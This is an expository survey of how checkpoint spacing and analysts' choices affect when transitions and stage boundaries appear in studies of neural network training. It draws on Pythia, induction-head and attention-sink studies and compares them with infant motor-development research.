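# Checkpoint spacing and after-the-fact choice of stage boundaries in studies of neural network training

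## Checkpoints, transitions and stage boundaries

A neural network acquires its abilities during training, a long series of small adjustments to its weights. The weights are the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Researchers studying how an ability developed usually cannot examine every adjustment, so they work from checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular points in training. They test each copy or analyze its internal workings, as they would a finished network. Many then divide the training into stages. For example, a language model might learn the frequencies of single words in one stage and begin to use context in the next. These stages may reflect how the network developed, but they may also depend partly on the spacing of the checkpoints or on decisions the analyst made after seeing the results.

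Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each training step, the model predicts every next token in a batch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. The loss measures how bad the predictions were. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the batch. A training run is the whole series of steps, from random initial weights to the final ones. A seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data, so runs of the same design with different seeds produce different networks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that the runs mostly developed alike. Two runs at the largest size differed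 from the rest, and both had sudden spikes in their loss.

### The checkpoint grid

The checkpoint grid is the set of steps at which checkpoints exist or are analysed. A linearly spaced grid has a constant number of steps between checkpoints. In a log-spaced grid, each step is a constant multiple of the previous one, for example 1, 2, 4, 8. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, an analyst can place any event to within 1,000 steps. That is good precision at step 100,000 but too coarse for anything that happens in the first few hundred steps. A doubling grid covers that early period with nine or ten checkpoints but has none between steps 65,536 and 131,072. Mixed grids start log-spaced and later become linear.

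Much of the research on language model training uses the same checkpoint grid, which mixes logarithmic and even spacing. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) described a family of models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, built for studying training and released with 154 checkpoints per model. The checkpoints are at step 0 (the random initial weights), at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, and at every 1,000th step from 1,000 to 143,000. At each step the model processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, which adds up to about 300 billion over the run. According to the *Pythia-70M* model card, EleutherAI, the research group behind the models, added step 0 and the log-spaced steps only when it retrained the whole suite.

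| Pythia checkpoint (step) | Tokens processed so far | Steps to the next checkpoint | Next step as a multiple of this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.54 billion | 256 | 2.0 |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 488 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 142,000 | 297.8 billion | 1,000 | 1.007 |

In relative terms the grid stays coarse up to step 2,000 and only then begins to tighten.

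Studies often analyse far fewer checkpoints than are available, because each one must be evaluated separately. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, with none between steps 3,000 and 13,000. *The Ignition Index* (2026) used 19, with the step number roughly doubling each time up to step 64,000 and then skipping to the end of training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) used none between steps 512 and 3,000 for the Pythia model with one billion weights. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) covered several model families and used about 20 linearly spaced checkpoints per model, roughly one every 20 billion tokens, or about 9,500 Pythia steps. One of these studies may therefore miss an event that another could detect, although both used the same public models.

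### Transitions, curves and boundaries

A transition is a change in a measured property of the network that is fast relative to the periods before and after it. The underlying change happens in the weights, whether or not anyone saved a checkpoint near that step. Researchers see it only through a curve, which they draw by computing a measure at each checkpoint and connecting the plotted values. A jump, bump or plateau in that curve therefore depends on the measure and the checkpoint spacing as well as on the network.

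In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tracked the token-loss difference in a single run with a checkpoint every 100 steps. This measure is the loss at the 50th token of a passage minus the loss at the 500th, and it grows as the model makes better use of earlier text to predict later text, an ability known as in-context learning. Over all text, the measure jumped suddenly, but the jump disappeared when they included only positions where copying from earlier in the passage could not supply the right token. The network's ability to copy changed quickly, with no comparable jump in its use of context where copying could not help. A reader who had only the all-text curve would have credited the jump to in-context learning as a whole.

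When a change appears to happen can also depend on the measure. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tracked a model's growing ability to complete a repeated pair of tokens, and found that accuracy rose slightly later than three other measures of the same development. Accuracy counts only the model's top choice, so it stays the same even if the right token climbs from 50,257th place in the model's ranking to second.

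A steep curve can come from parts that change slowly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes controlled experiments in which many components develop gradually, their contributions add up, and only the total rises sharply. In such a network, no single part switches on at the jump.

A stage boundary is the training step that an analyst or an algorithm chooses as the end of one stage and the start of the next. Van der Wal and colleagues, for instance, name an "initial learning phase" between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and a "critical learning phase" between steps 10,000 and 100,000. These powers of ten are convenient marks on a logarithmic axis for roughly where several curves bend, not the exact steps at which the networks changed character.

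Boundaries chosen by an algorithm also depend on what the analyst supplies, though they look less arbitrary. *The Ignition Index* used a changepoint algorithm, which estimates where the statistical properties of an ordered series shift, and it placed a boundary at step 256 in the Pythia model with 410 million weights. The measure was an index of how well simple classifiers can read grammatical information out of each layer, and it averaged 39.57 before the boundary and 66.02 after it. The nearest alternatives open to the algorithm were steps 128 and 512, and the researchers had required at least three checkpoints per segment. The boundary is the output of a procedure with particular settings, and more evidence is needed to show that the network itself changed at step 256.

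### Induction heads and the argument from shared timing

The most studied transition in language models is the formation of induction heads. Transformers, the standard design for language models, consist of stacked layers, each containing attention heads that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" occurred earlier and the text has again reached "Ada", the head gives high weight to the token that followed "Ada" the last time, which raises the probability of "Lovelace". It also does this for random tokens, so it does not rely on a memorised list of pairs. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which passes to each position information about the token just before it, so ordinary one-layer models do not form induction heads. Researchers detect induction heads using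 the prefix-matching score. They feed the model a random sequence twice and measure how much attention a head gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, based an argument about mechanism on the timing of this transition. In-context learning, which they measured by the token-loss difference, was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. None of this happened in one-layer models.

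Shared timing counts as evidence because, if a component produces a behaviour, the behaviour should be missing before the component forms and appear along with it. For large models the window covers perhaps 1 or 2% of training, so two unrelated events would seldom both fall in it. However, the coincidence does not show which event produced the other, or whether some third change produced both. Olsson and colleagues graded this evidence as only correlational. They also named a rival explanation, that other heads which build on the output of earlier layers might form in the same window.

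They then tried to change when induction heads form by altering the architecture. Each position's key, the vector that determines how much attention the position attracts, could now blend in the key of the token before it, which lets a single layer function as an induction head. With this change, in-context learning developed in one-layer models and appeared earlier in deeper ones. This is much stronger evidence of a link between induction heads and in-context learning than the coincidence in timing alone, though they considered it weak for large models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the same link in a very small model whose behaviour can be described by 19 quantities. The three that make up an induction head dominate, and their growth drives the drop in loss. Training follows nearly the same course when only those three are free to change.

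Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later narrowed the claim in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, a study of few-shot learning in 12 models. In few-shot learning, a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model must do the next one. They found that this ability depends mainly on function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Many of these heads start out as induction heads and change later in training. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random.

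Şahin and colleagues trained a model while leaving out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. Its final accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% below that of a normally trained model, and its token-loss difference never jumped suddenly. Yet on 34 tasks whose answers could not be copied from the prompt, it averaged 19.5% against the normal model's 20.6%. With stricter prompts that removed any example sharing the answer, it did better than the normal model, 22.1% against 15.1%, and the two models acquired the ability at similar times. The main comparison used only one seed per condition, but together with Yin and Steinhardt's result it strongly suggests that the shared window was evidence about the mechanism for copying, and that researchers read too much into it when they took it as evidence about the mechanism for in-context learning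 in general.

Even where the inference is sound, it can be no more precise than the dates. If a component is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, its date is known only to within that interval, and the same is true of the behaviour. The component came first if its interval ends before the behaviour's begins, but if both changes fall between the same two checkpoints, either could have come first. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports such a tie in two Pythia models. Between steps 512 and 1,000, an interval of about a billion tokens, a characteristic pattern in the weights of the previous-token head went from the bottom few per cent of heads to the top tenth. The head's behaviour settled in the same interval, so that "neither leads". The weight pattern could therefore have prepared the behaviour or followed from it.

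The date also depends on the rule used to assign it. Aoyama and colleagues fit a chain of straight segments to the prefix-matching curve and take the first bend as the moment of emergence. From many runs, they derive a formula in which the date depends on batch size and sequence length but not on model size. With Pythia's values, it gives roughly 0.8 billion tokens, near step 390. van der Wal and colleagues match step 1,000, where their models' answers stop being random, to the start of Olsson's window. Xu dates a head from the first analysed checkpoint at which its score passes a threshold, so in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, heads that crossed at steps 600 and 2,900 would both be dated to step 3,000. All of these dates are consistent with induction heads forming early in training, but an argument that one thing formed before another needs to date both by the same rule.

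### What the grid hides and what the analyst chooses

The first of two problems in these cases is that the public checkpoints leave gaps. No analysis of the public Pythia checkpoints can recover the order of events between steps 512 and 1,000. For other model families, the record begins even later. Xu notes that the earliest public checkpoint of OLMo 1B comes after 2 billion tokens, and that of OLMoE, a related model, after 20 billion. As Xu points out, the left of those curves is blank because no earlier checkpoints were published, not because nothing developed. More checkpoints can help. For *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), the researchers found the public checkpoints too widely spaced, so they trained a small Pythia model from scratch and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They could then see induction scores begin to rise just before the influence measure they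 were studying.

Even with a checkpoint at every step, researchers must still choose the measure, the threshold, the number of stages and the checkpoints to examine closely. They often choose after seeing the curves, a problem statisticians call "forking paths". *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) first inspected accuracy and similarity curves for signs of transitions, then chose four checkpoints of a Pythia model, at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, for detailed comparison. That is a sensible way to limit the use of a compute-intensive method, but it means that differences between the four checkpoints are not independent evidence that transitions lie between them. They might have been if the researchers had fixed the selection rule before training the runs, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) did. Denser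 checkpoints also add places where an analyst could put a boundary.

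## How a checkpoint grid hides, merges and misdates transitions

Researchers who test a network at saved checkpoints can date a change only to the interval between two checkpoints, and a more precise test would not narrow that interval. For example, a network that gained an ability at step 1,010 and one that gained it at step 1,990 can give the same results at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

Researchers usually still report a single date, often the first checkpoint at which the ability is present. That date can be late by up to the full gap between checkpoints. Using the midpoint instead halves the largest possible error, but the midpoint depends on the scale. Between steps 512 and 3,000, it is step 1,756 on a linear axis and about step 1,239 on a logarithmic axis.

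If an ability is already present at the earliest checkpoint, that checkpoint gives only an upper limit on when the ability appeared. *Crosscoding Through Time* places an "initial milestone" in the development of OLMo 1B at 2 billion tokens. The public checkpoints in Xu's study of that model also begin there. If both studies used the same release, the milestone could have come at any point in the first 2 billion tokens.

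These uncertainties add up when an analyst compares two dates. Suppose change A falls between steps a₁ and a₂, and change B between b₁ and b₂. The delay from A to B is between b₁ − a₂ and b₂ − a₁. When both changes fall in the same interval of d steps, this range runs from −d to d, so the analyst can't tell which came first. Two separate jumps in one measure that fall in the same interval look like a single larger jump.

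A change that reverses before the next checkpoint leaves no trace. Xu's data contain a reversal that only one checkpoint reveals. For one attention head in Pythia 1B, Xu tracked the participation ratio, which measures how many different directions the head's outputs spread over. It was 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens, 27.4 at 0.54 billion, 13.2 at 1.07 billion and 48.1 at 6.3 billion. Without the checkpoint at 0.54 billion tokens, the ratio would appear to rise steadily. More peaks may have occurred between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens, where Xu gives no values for this measure.

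### Abrupt and gradual changes inside a gap

Plotting software draws the line between two checkpoints, and the line's slope is the change in the measure divided by the number of steps between them. If a score ranges from 0 to 1 and the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the plotted line cannot rise faster than 0.001 per step. The plotted slope is therefore a lower limit on the network's steepest rate of improvement between the two checkpoints, which could have been a hundred times higher.

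To see that a change took time, an analyst needs a checkpoint from partway through it. If the change lasts w steps and checkpoints are d steps apart, with d greater than w, the chance of this is w/d, provided the timing of the change is unrelated to the grid. On a 1,000-step grid, a 100-step change has a one in ten chance of containing a checkpoint. If it contains none, its plot could look the same as that of a change lasting the whole interval.

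A sparse grid that records intermediate values can sometimes rule out one big jump. If a measure only ever rises, no single jump can be larger than the biggest rise between neighbouring checkpoints. Such a measure that reads 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at five checkpoints cannot have made most of its climb at once, although it could still have climbed in four sudden steps. However, a big rise between neighbouring checkpoints does not show that the change was sudden.

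### Where each kind of grid is coarse

On a log-spaced grid with ratio r, the checkpoint after step t is at step rt. The gap is (r − 1)t, so the uncertainty in a transition's date stays at the same fraction of the date. On a linearly spaced grid, the gap is always d steps, so the relative uncertainty is d/t, which starts high and shrinks as training proceeds.

The gaps in a doubling grid become very large late in a long run. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used checkpoints from the first stage of training of OLMo 3, another model family, with step numbers that double from 1,000 to 1,024,000. The last of these intervals, from 512,000 to 1,024,000, covers 36% of the run of about 1.41 million steps. After that, the checkpoints get closer together again, down to 1,000 steps apart near the end.

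Pythia's public grid has the opposite weakness. Around step 1,000, when abilities begin to appear, each checkpoint still has about twice the step number of the one before it. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work in which several kinds of specialised attention heads appear between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Of the 154 public checkpoints, five fall in that range, inclusive, and 133 come after step 10,000.

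A different grid could have covered the early period much better without more checkpoints. If every step up to 10 had a checkpoint and each later checkpoint came at a step number 10% higher than the one before, the whole run would need about 110 checkpoints. About 18 of them would fall between steps 512 and 3,000, where Pythia has two. But after step 100,000 the gaps would exceed 10,000 steps, so the grid could miss a late event lasting 5,000 steps. Which grid is better depends on whether transitions tend to take longer as training goes on. A log-spaced grid puts about the same number of checkpoints in each transition if a typical transition lasts a fixed fraction of the training so far, while a linear grid does so if it lasts a fixed number of steps.

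Skipping checkpoints widens the gaps further. Van der Wal and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement between seeds at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, and then every 10,000 steps. They report that agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and settled near 0.5 around step 10,000, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Because they evaluated no checkpoints between steps 3,000 and 13,000, agreement could have settled anywhere in that range. They also end their "initial learning phase" at step 10,000, so this measure only loosely supports that boundary.

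Some measures depend on the spacing more directly, because they compare neighbouring checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal representations at each checkpoint and measured the angle between classifiers from consecutive checkpoints. The angle grew until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then shrank. Up to step 1,000, each gap on the Pythia grid is about twice the one before it, so some of the growth would appear even if the representations were changing at a steady rate per step.

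Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, asked whether the latest movement of a network's weights predicts their next movement. For each weight in a Pythia model, they compared the direction of movement over one 1,000-step interval with the direction over the following five intervals. In the large weight matrices of the 70-million-parameter model, agreement fell below one half, so the weights reversed direction more often than they kept it. The comparison uses only the net movement over each period, which leaves out any reversals within it. Wang and colleagues note that their readings depend on the checkpoint spacing, and closer checkpoints might give a different answer.

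Their method also needs a history of five equal intervals that starts after the learning rate finishes its initial increase at about step 1,430. The first point they could analyse was therefore step 7,000, after most of the early abilities have appeared.

A faulty checkpoint file is a further hazard. The public Pythia 1B checkpoint for step 116,000 appears to hold weights from a different run. The error is detectable because the weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 nearly match each other. An analyst who used only steps 96,000, 116,000 and 136,000 could not make this comparison, and could mistake the faulty file for a sudden change that later reversed.

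### The two grids behind the induction-head window

Olsson and colleagues, whose study made induction heads well known, used two very different checkpoint grids. They trained small models, with one to six layers, for 10,000 steps (about 10 billion tokens) and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, 200 in all. Their full-scale models, with up to 13 billion weights, had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, at steps doubling from 32 to 131,072, plus one or two at the end.

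At roughly a million tokens per step, the reported window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens contains about 50 of the small models' checkpoints but only one of the full-scale models', at step 4,096 (4.29 billion tokens). The full-scale checkpoints before and after it, at steps 2,048 and 8,192, fall at 2.15 and 8.59 billion tokens. The two largest models may have had no checkpoint in the window, because they processed more tokens per step after step 2,048 and so reached their next checkpoint later than 4.29 billion tokens.

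The table gives the interval within which an analyst could place a change on each of these grids, on the public Pythia grid, and on the thinner set of Pythia checkpoints in Xu's study. Figures are in billions of tokens, and those for the doubling grid assume a constant number of tokens per step.

| True time of the change | Every 50 steps (small models, 2022) | Doubling (full-scale models, 2022) | Public Pythia grid | Xu's Pythia checkpoints |
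|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | within about 0.05 | 1.07 to 2.15 | 1.07 to 2.10 | 1.07 to 6.29 |
| 3 | within about 0.05 | 2.15 to 4.29 | 2.10 to 4.19 | 1.07 to 6.29 |
| 9 | within about 0.05 | 8.59 to 17.2 | 8.39 to 10.5 | 6.29 to 21.0 |
| 100 | run already over | 68.7 to 137 | 98.6 to 101 | 79.7 to 300 |

The public Pythia grid has ten times as many checkpoints as the doubling grid of 2022, but they are hardly any closer together around the time when induction heads form.

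Olsson and colleagues wrote that the shape of the curves is harder to judge confidently for the full-scale models, which have only 14 or 15 checkpoints, than for the small models. The evidence that the change is abrupt therefore comes mainly from the small models. The full-scale models also went from low to high in-context learning at about the same point in training, but with one checkpoint inside the window, there is little evidence of how quickly they did so.

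### Attention circuits in three larger models

In June 2026 Xu studied whether induction heads form at the same time as attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token whatever it is. The study covered three models that each use about a billion weights per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. It used ten roughly log-spaced checkpoints per model, or eight for OLMoE according to the paper's limitations section.

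Xu scored each head by how much more attention it gives to a target token than to other tokens. The induction date is the first analysed checkpoint at which three or more heads score at least 50 times the baseline on the induction target. The sink date is the first analysed checkpoint at which half of all heads score at least 30 times the baseline on the first token. Each range in the table below runs from the checkpoint before one of these dates to the date itself.

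| Model | Induction heads: reported date and possible range (billion tokens) | Half of heads are sinks: reported date and possible range (billion tokens) | Sink date as a multiple of induction date: reported and possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 (1.07 to 6.3) | 300 (80 to 300) | 50 (13 to 280) |
| OLMo 1B | 23 (10 to 23) | 264 (117 to 264) | 11.5 (5 to 26) |
| OLMoE | 20 (any time up to 20) | 419 (104 to 419) | 21 (5 or more) |

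The order is secure in all three models, because the range for induction heads ends long before the range for sinks begins. This supports Xu's main conclusion for OLMo and OLMoE, that induction heads form and attention sinks spread in two separate transitions. The size of the delay is much less certain. Xu describes sinks as spreading after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as induction heads take to form in these two models, but a factor of five would fit the same checkpoints.

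Pythia is harder to interpret because its sinks began to spread early. The share of heads that were sinks passed 10% between steps 512 and 3,000, the same interval in which the induction heads formed. Two other milestones, for previous-token heads and for heads that attend to their own position, also fall in that interval. Xu attributes the shared date to the grid's resolution and does not treat it as evidence of a single combined transition. Xu adds in the limitations section that finer checkpoints would separate transitions that this grid merges.

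Two such checkpoints, at steps 1,000 and 2,000, are already public. Xu used the first in a side check on how much the scores vary by chance. The best induction head at step 1,000 scored 125 times the baseline, above the threshold of 50. At least one induction head therefore existed by 2.1 billion tokens, about a third of the 6 billion at which Xu says the induction function appears in this model.

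The grid also affects the claim that attention sinks spread suddenly in one model and gradually in the others. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint analysed. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition and contrasts it with a gradual ramp in Pythia, where the share rose from 10.9% to 29.7% between 6.3 and 21 billion tokens. Over these intervals, the share rose three times as fast per token in Pythia (1.28 percentage points per billion tokens) as in OLMo (0.43). The OLMo change is steeper only on a logarithmic axis, at about 54 points per doubling of training tokens, compared with 11 in Pythia.

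Neither calculation shows what happened during OLMo's interval of about 70,000 steps. Most of the sinks could have formed within a few hundred steps, or they could have accumulated throughout. Xu concedes that the underlying transition could be sharper or smoother than it appears. In Pythia, though, no head that had become a sink stopped being one at a later analysed checkpoint, so the share probably only rose. If so, no single jump can have been larger than about 19 points.

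Induction heads can form and then fade during training. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at the first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, scored 165 and 156 times the baseline, but by the end of training they had fallen to 3 and 1 times. Xu could follow their decline because they were still strong at that first checkpoint. Any head that formed and faded earlier is missing from the record, so the study's count of temporary induction heads is a lower bound.

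### Why the sampling theorem does not supply a spacing

The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem is a rule for spacing samples in signal processing. If a signal contains no frequency above some limit, evenly spaced samples taken at more than twice that limit are enough to reconstruct it exactly.

Researchers can use this to plan how often to sample a repeating signal. *Augmenting Circadian Biology Research With Data Science*, a paper on daily rhythms, recommends sampling a suspected 24-hour cycle at least every 12 hours. This is only a minimum, because samples exactly 12 hours apart might all fall where the wave crosses zero, making the data look flat.

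A transition in training happens once, so it has no period that could be used to set the checkpoint spacing, and its highest frequency is unknown. An instantaneous jump contains arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite sampling rate can reconstruct it. A smooth rise lasting w steps has little content at frequencies far above 1/w, so checkpoints a small fraction of w apart would capture it well. But the analyst would need to know roughly how fast the change is to choose that spacing, and the checkpoints are meant to reveal that speed. Versions of the sampling theorem for uneven samples, such as log-spaced ones, also require a known limit on the frequencies.

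Other fields have the same problem. *Fancies and Fallacies of Spatial Sampling With Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation (TMS)*, a paper on mapping the brain with magnetic pulses, notes that natural images contain virtually all spatial frequencies, so there may be no adequate sampling rate. The usual solution is to blur the image before sampling it, which removes the high frequencies along with the fine detail. Researchers could do the equivalent in training by averaging a measure over many steps around each checkpoint, but they would have to do so during the run, because the weights between checkpoints are not saved. Averaging would also make every abrupt transition look gradual.

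Researchers can choose the shortest change they want to resolve and report it. Placing five checkpoints inside a 500-step change requires saving one every 100 steps. For a run as long as Pythia's, that means 1,430 checkpoints, about nine times as many as were publicly released, and a 50-step change could still fall between two of them.

### Changes that an average hides

Training programs normally record the loss every step or every few steps, so the loss curve has almost no gaps. It can still hide transitions because it averages over many tokens that the network learns to predict at different times.

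Suppose the average loss falls by h over T steps through n separate, equal changes spread evenly in time. Each change lasts w steps and lowers the average loss by h/n, so it contributes a slope of h/(nw) while it is under way. About nw/T changes are under way at any moment, so the total slope is h/T, which doesn't depend on w. As long as the changes overlap, the average loss falls at the same rate whether each change is abrupt or slow, and saving more checkpoints would only add points to the same smooth line.

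*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), a method for finding such changes. POLCA divides the loss by token, so that each token in a test set has its own loss curve. Because predicting one token may take several skills, learned at different times, it also divides each token's loss by direction of movement in weight space.

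To choose the directions, they look for those in which the loss surface curves most sharply. At regular intervals during training they add the sharpest new direction to a list, at right angles to those already on it. Between one checkpoint and the next, the weights move some distance along each listed direction b. The part of a token's loss change that comes from this movement is approximately

(slope of the token's loss along b) × (distance moved along b),

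plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these amounts from the start of training gives each token one curve per direction. A clustering algorithm then groups the tokens whose curves have a similar shape.

The researchers tested the method on a small transformer that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right, and they checked whether any cluster had isolated this skill. When they clustered the tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the clusters largely matched the position of the digit in the answer, and at most 51% of the tokens in any cluster involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in the best cluster involved a carry.

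They also counted hidden breakthroughs. They dated each breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerated most, comparing each 100 steps with the 100 before. A cluster had a hidden breakthrough if the average breakthrough date of its tokens fell after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. None of the clusters from the ordinary loss curves had one, compared with 35.5% of the POLCA clusters. The ordinary curves were already split by token and measured at short intervals, but this was not enough to expose the later changes.

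The share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough depends heavily on which directions the analyst uses to divide the loss. With random directions, the best cluster still consisted of 90% carries, but only 3.1% of clusters had a hidden breakthrough. This low share is reassuring because it suggests that searching through many arbitrary directions does not by itself turn up many late, sharp changes.

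In a second experiment, on a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions that Kangaslahti and colleagues kept had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster, for example, consisted of places where the next word is "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Its curve along one direction changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. The network's predictions on those tokens may still have improved gradually, with movement in other directions offsetting the sudden change.

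POLCA still needs closely spaced checkpoints. The slope of a token's loss at one checkpoint predicts the change in loss well only if the weights have not moved far by the next. The researchers computed these values every 20 steps in the arithmetic experiment (an appendix table gives 5) and every 200 in the English one. They warn that fewer checkpoints, which may be unavoidable for larger models, would leave less signal for the clustering. Most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

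## Thinning a dense record and refilling a sparse one

Researchers who have a dense record can measure what a sparser one would have missed. They keep only the observations at regular intervals, repeat the analysis and check which conclusions still hold. They also need to vary the starting point, because keeping every tenth observation can mean the 1st, 11th and 21st or the 4th, 14th and 24th, and each of the ten possible offsets gives a different thinned record. If a conclusion holds at some offsets and fails at others, a study with that spacing would reach it only by luck.

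### Infant motor skills recorded daily

*What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (Adolph, Robinson and colleagues, 2008) reports a thorough test of this kind from developmental psychology. Parents of 11 infants noted in diaries each day whether their child had performed each of 32 motor skills, such as crawling or standing unsupported for three seconds. The researchers dropped series with too many missing days, leaving 261, each covering one skill in one infant. They then simulated every sampling interval from 2 to 31 days at every possible offset, filling each gap with the last value observed, which gave 495 thinned versions of each series.

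In the daily data, only 15.7% of the series were step-like, meaning that the skill appeared once and then either stayed or later disappeared for good. In the others, it switched between absent and present 3 to 72 times. One infant switched 21 times between standing and not standing over several weeks, while another stood every day after the first time. Once the simulated samples were two weeks apart, the two infants' records were indistinguishable.

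| Sampling interval | Step-like series | Mean switches per series | Mean error in onset age | Onset errors over 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 15.7% | 11.74 | 4.3 days | not given |
| Weekly | about 59% | 2.51 | 6.3 days | 7.7% |
| Monthly | 92.7% | 1.20 | 15.1 days | 37.5% |

The first widening of the sampling interval, from one day to two, caused much of the loss in detected switches. Adolph and Robinson (2011) reported in *Sampling Development* that the share detected fell from 100% to 57%.

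Adolph and colleagues used a running score to date the onset of a skill that comes and goes. Each day the score fell to 80% of its previous value, then rose by 1 if the infant had performed the skill, so it approached 5 if the infant performed the skill every day. Once the score passed 3.75, which takes seven consecutive days of performance starting from zero, a program traced it back to its last low point and took that as the onset. They had tuned these settings until the program agreed with their own reading of sample graphs. They also shuffled the days within each two-week block to get more estimates, and this shuffling accounts for the 4.3-day error in the daily data.

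As the sampling interval grew, the errors became mostly late dates. With two-day sampling, 19.5% of the dates were late and 20.1% were early. At 30 days, 59.0% were late, and the share of early dates had not changed. The rule for filling gaps contributes to this, because a skill that appears just after one observation counts as absent until the next. Researchers make the same error when they date a network's ability to the first checkpoint that has it.

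Some of the daily switches could be diary mistakes. Adolph and colleagues argue that mistakes would more likely hide switches than create them, because a parent who has seen a skill once expects to see it again. In a separate study of 95 parents, home visits agreed with similar diaries on 11 of 12 measures. So the switching is probably real, although the diaries record what an infant did that day, which may be less than the infant could do.

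### How sparse sampling creates steps and erases them

When a skill is scored only as present or absent, sparse sampling can make it seem to appear in a single step even if it came and went for weeks. Suppose the skill is absent at the first observation and present at the last, so the record switches between the two an odd number of times. Deleting an observation in between either leaves the number of switches unchanged or lowers it by two, so enough deletions leave only one.

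Sparse sampling of a continuous measure hides steps. The difference between two neighbouring observations is the sum of all the changes between them, so many small jumps look like a steady rise. Adolph and colleagues describe daily measurements of growth by Lampl and colleagues, in which an infant could grow 1.65 cm in one day and then not at all for days or weeks. Weekly measurements still show spurts, but fewer and larger ones, and quarterly measurements give the smooth curve of a standard growth chart. If spurts came every ten days, each quarter would contain about nine, so quarterly totals would be similar.

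The finer record also gave a clue to how bones grow. Researchers implanted sensors in lambs' leg bones and read them every 167 seconds. About 90% of the growth happened while the lambs were lying down, which they did for just over half the time. Quarterly measurements could not have shown this pattern, which suggests that bones lengthen when they are not bearing weight.

Studies of networks often turn a continuous measure into a yes-or-no one, as Xu's threshold for induction heads does. When checkpoints are sparse, such a threshold can make a head that switched on and off several times look as if it switched on once.

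Sparse sampling can also hide a whole stage. In *The Importance of Temporal Design*, Timmons and Preacher (2015) describe an analysis by Collins and Graham of how adolescents begin to use drugs. In monthly data, the adolescents went through separate stages of trying alcohol, tobacco and marijuana. Data collected every ten months showed no evidence of a separate tobacco stage, and the adolescents seemed to start alcohol and tobacco at about the same time. The two sets of data would lead to very different theories of why one drug leads to the next.

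### What carries over to networks

The percentages from the infant study do not apply to networks, because they depend on how often those skills switched and how long the unstable period lasted compared with the sampling interval. But networks do have similar reversals. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested language models at successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, and found that answers to some questions switched back and forth between right and wrong. Between 6.4% and 56.1% of questions had a correct answer at some checkpoint but a wrong one at the last. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, but an analyst who tested only the first and last checkpoints would count such a question as never learned.

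The choice of checkpoint can reverse a result. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training a model first on an artificial language improves its later grammar. In one model with 500 million weights, the method led by 2.93 points at step 10,000. Averaged over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, it trailed by 0.28 points, and it was ahead at only two of them. A study that saved a checkpoint every 6,000 steps could have included any one of the six, depending on where its grid started, and most would have given the opposite result to step 10,000.

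Networks are easier to study than infants in two respects. Testing a saved copy leaves the training run unchanged, whereas repeated testing can teach or bore a child. Researchers can also retrain a network from the same initial weights, so they can sometimes recover observations they missed the first time.

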